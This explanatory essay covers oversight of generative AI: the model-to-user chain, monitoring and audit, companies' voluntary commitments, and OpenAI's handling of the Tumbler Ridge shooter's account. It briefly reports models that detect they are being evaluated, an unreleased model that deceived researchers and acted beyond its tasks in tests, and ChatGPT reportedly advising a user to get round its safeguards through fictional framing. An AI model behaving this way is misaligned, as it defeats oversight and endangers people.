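# Oversight of generative AI by platforms and regulators

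## Who can see how generative AI is used

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. It uses a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters, which a company has adjusted by training on existing text and pictures until the output is useful. The leading models are general-purpose, meaning that they can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks by independent experts, defines general-purpose models in nearly the same way. A single model may help with school essays, answer a bank's customers and alter photographs of strangers, so the company that trained it cannot list its uses in advance.

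The company that built a generative AI model is usually the one that can notice when people use it harmfully. It also sets, applies and checks its own safety rules, and no outside body can compel it, an arrangement called self-regulation. People disagree about whether outsiders should check as well, and the answer depends partly on who can see how the models are used.

### The chain from model to user

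OpenAI both trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, so one company holds the model, the accounts and the conversations. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, calls this a first-party deployment in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). In a third-party deployment, another business builds its own product on the model. Snap did this with My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, which ran on OpenAI's technology at the time of that report. Snap's software sent requests to OpenAI's through an API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one company's programs use another's.

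A longer chain starts with the developer, the company or person that trains the model. Another party, the application builder, then makes a product with that model. A cloud company may sit between the two, running the model on its own machines. Platforms carry other people's AI tools or AI-made content. An app store lists the product, a hosting site such as Hugging Face lets people publish models and small apps, and a social network spreads what users make. The user is at the end of the chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) maps further intermediaries, including data-labelling services and software libraries, but most of those do their work before anyone uses the product.

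The long chain behind an AI application is fairly new. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) recall in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that in the early 2020s it was reasonable to hold the team behind an application to account, because the application was built mostly on cloud computing and standard code. Now that team may depend on a model whose developer only partly understands it and revises it without a published schedule.

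Regulators, auditors and researchers do not routinely receive data on how generative AI is used. A regulator, which is a public authority with legal powers, can demand records where a statute allows it. An auditor can see what a contract or law gives them access to. Researchers mostly rely on public posts and experiments on the product, unless a company gives them more.

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that even the companies inside the chain can generally see and control only the components they manage, and that typically nobody observes them all. When a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it out of the developer's sight, outsiders can study the model itself, but the filters, databases and instructions that a builder adds around it may stay hidden.

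### Two meanings of "individual developer"

Proposals for oversight above "the individual developer" are ambiguous about who that is. As the Center for American Progress notes in its glossary, people have long used "developer" for anyone who builds on somebody else's API. The phrase can therefore mean a company that spends heavily on training a model or one person who made an app with it over a weekend. The discussion below covers both, but uses "developer" for whoever trained the model and "application builder" for whoever made a product on top of it.

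An authority can know every leading developer by name, but there are far too many small builders for that. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of security on hosting sites, reports over 930,000 public AI apps on Hugging Face, 25,000 on Replicate and 8,000 on ModelScope. Builders on these sites can start from a template or copy an existing app's code. Hugging Face also hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

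The European Union's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues define a provider as anyone who makes a general-purpose model available to others, including a hosting site that did not train it, and a deployer as anyone who integrates the model into an application. A deployer that heavily modifies a model can also become a provider and take on both sets of duties.

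### One harmful image, step by step

Suppose a man has a photograph of a former colleague. He opens a photo-editing app, uploads the picture and types a request for a nude version. The app belongs to a two-person company that pays a large developer for the use of its image model. (The case is invented. For the developer's side of it, OpenAI's published terms will serve.)

The builder's server receives the photograph and the prompt. The builder also has the man's account details, perhaps an email address and a payment card. It forwards the request to the developer and largely chooses what information about him to include. OpenAI asks builders to attach a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each user. It asks them to hash the user's email address or username first, which scrambles it so that the code does not reveal the person. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also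 advises builders to link every upload to a user. But the identifier is only a recommendation, and without it the developer sees the requests as coming from a single business customer.

OpenAI, the developer, now has a chance to catch the request. By default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Some approved customers have Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. Whatever the customer's settings, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and holds suspected cases for manual review. The woman in the photograph is an adult, so that scan finds nothing. If the model doesn't refuse and no other filter blocks the request, the model returns the picture.

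If the builder had reached the model through a cloud company, the developer might have seen none of this. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out other firms' models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. AWS then looks for abuse itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets different rules for different models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic that its classifiers (programs that sort content by risk) have flagged, while for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it keeps all traffic. In both cases, AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and does not share it with the developer.

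The man saves the file and posts it on a social network under a false name. The builder and the developer can no longer track it. The network has the image, the account and the number of views and reposts on its own service. It doesn't have the prompt, and it doesn't know which app made the image unless the file carries a label that survived the upload.

A friend alerts the woman, and she complains to the network, the only company she can name. She tells it that she did not consent, which none of the companies could have known from the picture. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to have a process for removing such images when a victim notifies them. In an essay on AI risk that traces this kind of abuse through the whole system, the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that deepfake detectors cannot identify every such image and argues that victims should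 ultimately set the standard for removal.

Complaints about a generative AI app often reach only the app's builder, even when they come from the app's own users. The Center for American Progress found in 2024 that people using My AI reported bad outputs only to Snapchat. Google Play, Google's app store, required generative AI apps to have a reporting button but did not require builders to forward the reports, so the model's developer may never learn what its model did.

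The table gives the position of each party, assuming that the developer runs the model itself and keeps ordinary logs.

| Party | Prompt | Image | User's identity | Spread | Victim's complaint | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | At most a code | No | Only if someone forwards it | Further requests from the user or the whole app |
| Application builder | Yes | Yes | Account details | No | Only if she can trace the app | The user's account, or the feature |
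| App store | No | No | Who installed the app | No | Only if she can trace the app | Distribution of the app through the store |
| Social network | No | Once he posts it | Account details, perhaps false | On its own service | Yes | The post and the account |
| Regulator | On demand | On demand | On demand | On demand | If she files one | Whatever the law lets it order |

Only the network can take down this post. The builder can ban the man from its app but cannot recall the file. The developer's surest option is to cut off the builder, which also cuts off every innocent user of the app. OpenAI can also block a single safety identifier, though it currently describes such blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and a block achieves little if the builder lets the same person open a new account. Among companies not in the table, a payment firm can refuse to serve an app that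 sells such pictures, and a search engine can drop known copies from its results.

### Testing, monitoring, audit and enforcement

People use "oversight" for four activities that turn up different things.

Testing before release means putting prompts to a model in a controlled setting before the public has it. For the image model, testers might try thousands of wordings and count how many produce a nude picture of a real person. They can try requests that no user has thought of yet and find a fault before it has hurt anyone, but they cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can also behave differently when given the same input twice, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST based on workshops and a review of 87 papers. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which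 raises the suspicion that they act differently in tests. Percy and d'Avila Garcez call the difference between test results and behaviour in the world the "evaluation gap", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Usage monitoring means observing what people do with a system after its release, by scanning, sampling or counting. (NIST uses "monitoring" more broadly, to include such things as whether the servers stay up.) Monitoring can reveal that one account has made the same sort of picture of forty women, which no test would predict and no single request would show. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or coordinates several accounts. Where OpenAI keeps no customer content, its existing checks cover each interaction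 separately. In August 2026 it previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and gives its staff only the category and severity of an alert.

Intent is harder to determine than behaviour. Rao and colleagues cite the makers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, who acknowledge that the tool cannot definitively determine why someone made a request. This limitation matters when a company must decide whether a conversation is fantasy or a plan. A company's referral threshold is the level of apparent danger at which it passes a user's conversations to the police.

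An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone other than the team responsible, and it ends in a reported judgement. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how an audit differs from monitoring, a question Rao and colleagues leave open. One workable distinction is that usage monitoring examines users, while an audit examines the company. If the developer claims to block nearly all requests for fake nudes, an auditor can check a sample of the logs for requests that a faulty filter missed and therefore didn't flag.

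What an audit finds depends on which parts of a system the auditor examines. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply. The employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. An auditor who tested only the model that wrote the reply might find nothing wrong.

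Enforcement means making someone comply or punishing them for not complying. Companies enforce their own terms by closing accounts. Where the law allows, a regulator can fine a company, order changes and demand internal messages to learn who knew about a problem and when. Testers and usage monitors would not see those messages, and an auditor would need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access. Enforcement usually comes after the harm.

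Some laws therefore require companies to write risk assessments in advance, setting out the harms their services may cause and how they will reduce them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires one from each designated service, meaning a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has placed under the Act's strictest duties. The assessment must cover systemic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of society. The Digital Services Act uses that term for risks from the design, operation or use of a service with very wide reach, while the AI Act uses it for risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

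An incident report is a notice, filed after the event, telling an authority or a public database that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT each run a public collection of AI incidents. As Rao and colleagues note, such databases each apply their own criteria, so the woman's case might be included in one but not another.

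## Voluntary promises by AI companies and how far they were kept

The first argument for oversight above the developer is that a single company may miss misuse that is spread across several. If the man who altered his former colleague's photograph uses five different apps to make pictures of ten women, each company may see a minor problem or none.

Companies could close some of those gaps by sharing more information. People who want an outside overseer doubt that this would be enough, because they think companies have weak incentives to act on what they learn. A developer earns money from releasing a model, while much of the harm falls on people who never used it. A company that delays a release out of caution may also lose customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts much of this, writing that a commercial "race to the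 bottom" can make AI's risks more acute and that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees about the race but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

Companies also decide for themselves what counts as too dangerous. They set different thresholds, and no electorate chose them to do so. One example is OpenAI's rule on when to refer a user to the police. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) describes another, OpenAI's plan to allow adult content for users who passed an age check. By this account, safety staff warned about the plan and the company went ahead with it. The account comes from a single news report, and Sawaf offers it as an illustration, not as evidence.

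Sawaf thinks the problem is that companies judge their own models, however conscientious they are. On this view, a company that does so is like a football team that referees its own match. It is doing safety engineering, which can be good work, but it is not governing anything. The analogy explains why a company's verdict on itself carries little authority, but not whether an outsider would reach better verdicts.

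The remaining claim is that outsiders cannot verify what companies tell them, so they cannot know whether a promise has been kept. Researchers have been able to test this claim because the largest developers made a set of public promises in 2023.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments had no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them. President Trump later revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, but the companies' promises stayed in place.

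The promises covered less than the publicity suggested, because neither version applied to the models people were already using. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's best existing model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For the commitment on reports from outsiders, for instance, they checked whether the company offered bounties or prizes for finding weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered AI. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately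 scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues' detailed results give the following averages for each commitment.

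| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and privacy | 55% |
| Share information on risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find faults, with outside experts too (red-teaming) | 35% |
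| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Encourage outsiders to report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights, another name for parameters, from theft | 23% |

The top figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or images received those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which would still have put the commitment first.

The lowest figure also needs correcting, because the abstract gives 17% and the results give 23%. The figures differ because Palantir gets full marks for protecting model weights in the detailed results, but Wang and colleagues elsewhere list it among the companies that scored zero. On either figure, most signatories had published nothing to show that they were guarding their models against theft.

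On the individual indicators, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse, real authority or resources. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

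The 53% figure measures public disclosure rather than the share of promises kept. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, but a company that guarded its weights well without saying so publicly scored zero for it. Security teams sometimes have good reasons for keeping quiet. A company could also score for describing a practice that it followed badly, because the researchers couldn't check what happened inside the company. They were lenient when the wording was vague, and gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its services prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. The scores can't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, because there is no record of what the companies would have done without them.

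The exercise does support the claim about verification, since a team of researchers went through hundreds of documents and still could not establish whether many of the promises had been kept. Some companies had also judged their own compliance generously. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models that Wang and colleagues had already counted as public reporting. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

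In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, several people called the voluntary commitments a good first step, saying they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers watch prototypes of possible rules in action. Wang and colleagues also say that voluntary commitments let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and use one approach across countries with different laws. They recommend keeping the commitments voluntary but having each one specify what evidence is sufficient, fit the signatory's business, and require a published account, perhaps after six months.

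### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, is a broader measure of what outsiders can find out. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose model.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its testing, and 36 its use after release.

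The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, half as many as the year before. Of those that declined, one said it didn't see itself as an AI developer and another said its team was too busy. The researchers used public material to compile reports for six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Two people separately scored every indicator. Each company could then contest its draft score or disclose more, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

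The final average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the test became harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers tightened several others because companies had been earning points for useless statements, such as that a language model can generate text. The set of companies also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from the university's AI institute, gives the same caution about the comparison. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The declines also ranged from two points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at the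 French developer Mistral, so the companies' own choices probably account for some of the change.

Companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to oversee how people use AI. None published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, said they lacked information from the companies deploying their models about how much people used the models and for what purposes. This directly supports the idea that each company has only part of the information about how people use AI.

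Seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their risk thresholds, the levels at which they would, for example, refuse to release a model. Twelve published tests of what their models could do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM gave outsiders enough material to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about ability than risk because good ability results attract customers, while candid risk results attract lawsuits.

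There was progress on protecting model weights, the White House promise that had scored worst. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The two studies cover different sets of companies, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But it seems that researchers with no legal powers can get companies to disclose more by publishing a ranking, at least while the companies are willing to take part.

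### Companies that held back and staff who left

Disclosure is weak evidence of restraint, since a company can be open about a model it should never have released. AI companies showed little restraint in 2023. Sawaf recalls that an open letter that year called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No developer paused, and one of the most visible signatories announced a competing AI venture within weeks.

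The record in 2026 was more mixed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on September 28 the company confirmed it would not release the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected to launch it in October, and people expected it to be much better at working without human help.

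OpenAI cancelled the model, although a simple version of the argument about competition would predict its release. Internal checks can therefore stop a valuable product even while companies are competing. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided how much to tell the public about them. Outsiders cannot tell from one cancelled model how many others were released with results close to the standard's limit.

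Anthropic held back earlier in the process. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making a model behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

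Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But Amodei's essay also proposes principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside audits. His company had just restrained itself, and he was asking for a law that would bind both it and its competitors.

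By then, some employees had lost confidence in the internal checks. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). According to the same newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. The trade site Digital Market Reports wrote that Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

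Two resignations can't show how often internal checks fail, because satisfied employees stay and rarely make news. Robinson's resignation is more troubling for outsiders because safety reports are a large part of the information the public has, and Robinson, who was in charge of writing them, came to distrust the company.

### Objections to an outside overseer

Developers know their models better than anyone else and can act on that knowledge without waiting for a hearing. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example. Even Sawaf, who rejects self-regulation outright, grants that only the developer can see deeply into a model's workings, and adds that outside regulators still depend on developers' reports and cooperation. But an overseer could examine the developer's own checks afterwards, or require them before a release, without replacing them. Sawaf cites financial audit, bank supervision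 and American drug approval as fields where outsiders have access to the internal processes they oversee, and proposes a separate system, outside the developer's control, that would judge a model's behaviour as it runs. Because that system is only a proposal, the older examples are better evidence that an overseer can have inside access and remain independent, although the comparison is limited because AI models change faster than banks.

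Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible, and that companies should set the boundaries first, with government building rules around them later. The scoring projects partly counter this argument, because comparing a company's promises with its publications takes patience more than inside knowledge, and software can now do some of it. When Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for disclosures by six companies, it found information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information that the humans had found on eight. Experts still had to discard its irrelevant results.

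However, neither project tested a model. Deciding whether a model's deceptive behaviour in a test should block its release is much harder, and a regulator without skilled staff would probably accept the developer's view. Wang and colleagues note that most AI policies are so recent that there is little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory ones work better. Schmidt's objection remains serious on technical questions.

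Another worry is that rules would protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire and would concentrate power. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. An industry-wide slowdown might well benefit whichever company is ahead when it starts.

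The White House scores give Howard's side some support. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten signatories 41%. Large companies can afford staff to write policies and run tests, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. The transparency index is evidence for the other side, because two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66, above Google's 41 and OpenAI's 35. Small companies can evidently afford to publish information, though red-teaming and round-the-clock monitoring cost more. Lawmakers could limit the heaviest duties to companies that train the most capable models. That would spare the two-person photo app but do little about the pictures people make with it.

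Howard's warning about surveillance applies most strongly to the first step in the argument, the gaps between companies. Joining up the companies' partial views would require combining their users' records. A central body with prompts from every major developer would hold people's medical worries, legal troubles and private fantasies, which a government could demand or a thief could steal. Developers already scan requests and keep logs, so users are monitored under the current arrangement too, but their records are kept apart.

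Much of the case for oversight does not depend on collecting user data. Wang and colleagues did not read any users' conversations, and an official would not need to read any to review the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. But inspecting one developer would not reveal that the man with the photograph had used five apps under five names. Finding that out would require comparing user records across companies, including the records of people who had done nothing wrong.

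## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's decision not to call the police

On February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had noticed her ChatGPT account, closed it and decided not to tell the police.

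OpenAI could find this account without combining several companies' records, because it runs ChatGPT itself. People have since argued over what OpenAI should have done with what it found, and whether it should be the one to write the rule on when to call the police.

### The flag, the ban and the letter

OpenAI gave its version of events in a February 26 letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. But they did not find "credible and imminent planning", which the company's referral threshold required at the time, so OpenAI did not call the police.

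The ban apparently did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. It then shared that account with the police. O'Leary does not say when Van Rootselaar opened it or what she used it for.

Solomon and three other ministers had met the company two days before the letter. O'Leary told them that OpenAI had already loosened its rule. "Several months ago" it had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and its criteria now took account of users who might be about to commit violence even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rule if it discovered the account today.

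This is less informative than it sounds, because a company can loosen any rule until it catches one known case, and O'Leary doesn't say how many other people the company reports to the police under the new rule. If the looser rule was in force before February, reviewing old bans under it might have turned up this account, but O'Leary doesn't mention such a review.

OpenAI also promised direct contacts for Canadian police, helplines matched to the user's location, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. The company can revise these promises on its own, as it can the White House commitments.

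### The reported chats and the lawsuits

In September 2026 the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine alleged that the chatbot had vividly discussed violence in a classroom and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Vennavally-Rao (2026), who was still waiting for answers from OpenAI, reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the federal government said the magazine's report raised "serious questions".

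If the report is accurate, the failure began before any reviewer saw the account, because OpenAI's model was helping a user evade its rules. A fictional frame would also make a reviewer's job harder, since many people write violent stories. But the report can't show whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable, because that depends on what the flagged account contained before the ban, and the reviewers didn't have the second account to consider. The full logs might settle this. OpenAI tried to keep them secret and lost, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

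By then, families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in northern California. In early September, 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, began suing OpenAI and its co-founder Sam Altman in the same court (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

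OpenAI responded with dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers said that any legal action belonged in British Columbia. A few days later, the province sued OpenAI in California over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

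The argument about British Columbia is over where the cases should be heard. It does not settle whether a company that has read a threatening conversation has a legal duty to the potential victims. A ruling on that duty could set a threshold for police referrals at every chatbot company before any legislature does.

### How a conversation reaches the police

O'Leary's letter outlines OpenAI's process, and any company that reports users to the police after scanning their chats needs roughly the same parts.

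Monitoring starts with a classifier, which might score each message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a banned use such as planning violence. Conversations that score above a cut-off chosen by the company go into a queue for human reviewers, and the rest usually go unread. If the cut-off is high, the system misses people who only hint at what they mean to do, but lowering it fills the queue with conversations from crime novelists, gamers and people angry at their boss.

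The reviewer then reads the flagged conversation and has to judge whether the person means it. It is often impossible to tell from the text alone, a limitation the Clio paper acknowledges in its own tool. The main argument for referring doubtful cases to the police is that they can visit the person's home, find out whether there is a gun in the house and call the school, none of which a reviewer can do.

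The referral threshold sets how sure a reviewer must be that a user is dangerous before the company calls the police. Closing an account requires only a broken rule, so some users look dangerous enough to ban but not to report, as Van Rootselaar did in June 2025. A ban alone is an odd response to such a person, because the company stops seeing the account's activity just when it has become suspicious, and nobody else starts looking.

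If the company refers a user to the police, it has to find the right force and send enough information for officers to act. An American company may know little about a user in a small Canadian town beyond an email address and a rough location. The ministers asked for direct police contacts to avoid delays in referrals.

None of these steps applies to an open-weight model running on someone's home computer.

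### Why most referrals would be false alarms

People who plan a massacre are extremely rare, so even a very good process will mostly send the police names of people who are not planning one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who are really planning an attack. The scanner catches 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other accounts, which comes to about 100,000. Reviewers read everything in the queue. They keep 72 of the 90 real cases and 1 in 100 of the false flags, or about 1,000. The police receive 1,072 referrals, and the share that are real is

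72 ÷ (72 + 1,000) ≈ 6.7%, or about one in fifteen.

The process in this example is excellent. The scanner is 900 times as likely to flag a planner as anyone else (90% against 0.1%), and the reviewers are 80 times as likely to keep a planner as a false flag (80% against 1%). Together, the two steps multiply the odds that an account belongs to a planner by 72,000. But the odds started at about one in a million, so they end at about 0.07 to 1.

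The process also misses 28 planners, 10 at the scanner and 18 at review. After an attack by any of them, people would want a lower threshold, and the company could lower it at either stage. It could tell reviewers to refer cases more readily, so that they refer 85 of the 90 real cases but also 5 in 100 of the false flags. Or it could lower the scanner's cut-off, so that the scanner catches 97 of the 100 planners but wrongly flags 1 in 100 of everyone else, with reviewers working as before.

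| Setting | Accounts to review | Planners referred | Others referred | Real share of referrals | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 100,000 | 72 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 | 28 |
| Reviewers refer more readily | About 100,000 | 85 | 5,000 | 1 in 60 | 15 |
| Scanner flags more | About 1 million | 78 | 10,000 | 1 in 130 | 22 |

Telling reviewers to refer more readily finds 13 more planners and sends 4,000 more innocent people to the police, or about 300 for each extra planner. Lowering the scanner's cut-off sends about 1,500 innocent people to the police for each extra planner found. At five minutes a conversation, it also increases the reviewers' reading time from roughly 8,300 hours to 83,000, and tired reviewers would probably make worse decisions than the table assumes. After June 2025, OpenAI changed its referral criteria, but so far it has promised only to reassess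 the scanner's thresholds from time to time.

The results depend heavily on the assumed number of planners, and nobody, including the companies, knows the true number. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, 720 of the 1,720 referrals under the original settings, or 42%, would involve real planners.

One in fifteen may not be a bad rate when the warning concerns mass murder. Some of the other fourteen may be suicidal and glad that somebody came. Others may only have written a short story or had a bad night, and for them an armed officer at the door could be frightening or dangerous. How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the police respond, which the company doesn't control.

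A single shooting can't prove that a threshold for referring users to the police was wrong, because any workable threshold lets some attackers through. To judge OpenAI's rule, an outsider would need to know how many users the company refers, how many of those the police consider dangerous, and how many attackers the company had flagged but not referred. OpenAI's letter gives none of these numbers, though the police may have some of them.

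### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act on June 10, four months after the shooting. The bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), covers chatbots as well as social media. It applies to publicly accessible chatbots that work over the internet, hold human-like conversations and can simulate a lasting relationship such as friendship or therapy. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify, because a chatbot can be covered even if it wasn't designed for companionship.

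Under the bill, the duties apply automatically only to services above a certain number of users. The cabinet would set that number and could also add a smaller chatbot that it considers a significant risk. A model running entirely on someone's own computer appears to fall outside the definition because it does not communicate over the internet.

A regulated chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody, and then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open and staffed by people. The operator would also have to reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages violence. If the *Mother Jones* report is right, this last duty matters more in a case like Van Rootselaar's, because a user who presents a plan as fiction may never express an intention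 to carry it out.

The bill would require the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to write guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force. It does not compel companies to report anyone to the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test is looser than credible and imminent planning because it requires neither a plan nor urgency, though the Commission could advise reporting in only some of those cases.

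The bill does not require operators to search for harmful content either. In practice, a chatbot would need software to recognise a user in crisis before it could interrupt them, but that software need not send anything to a human reviewer.

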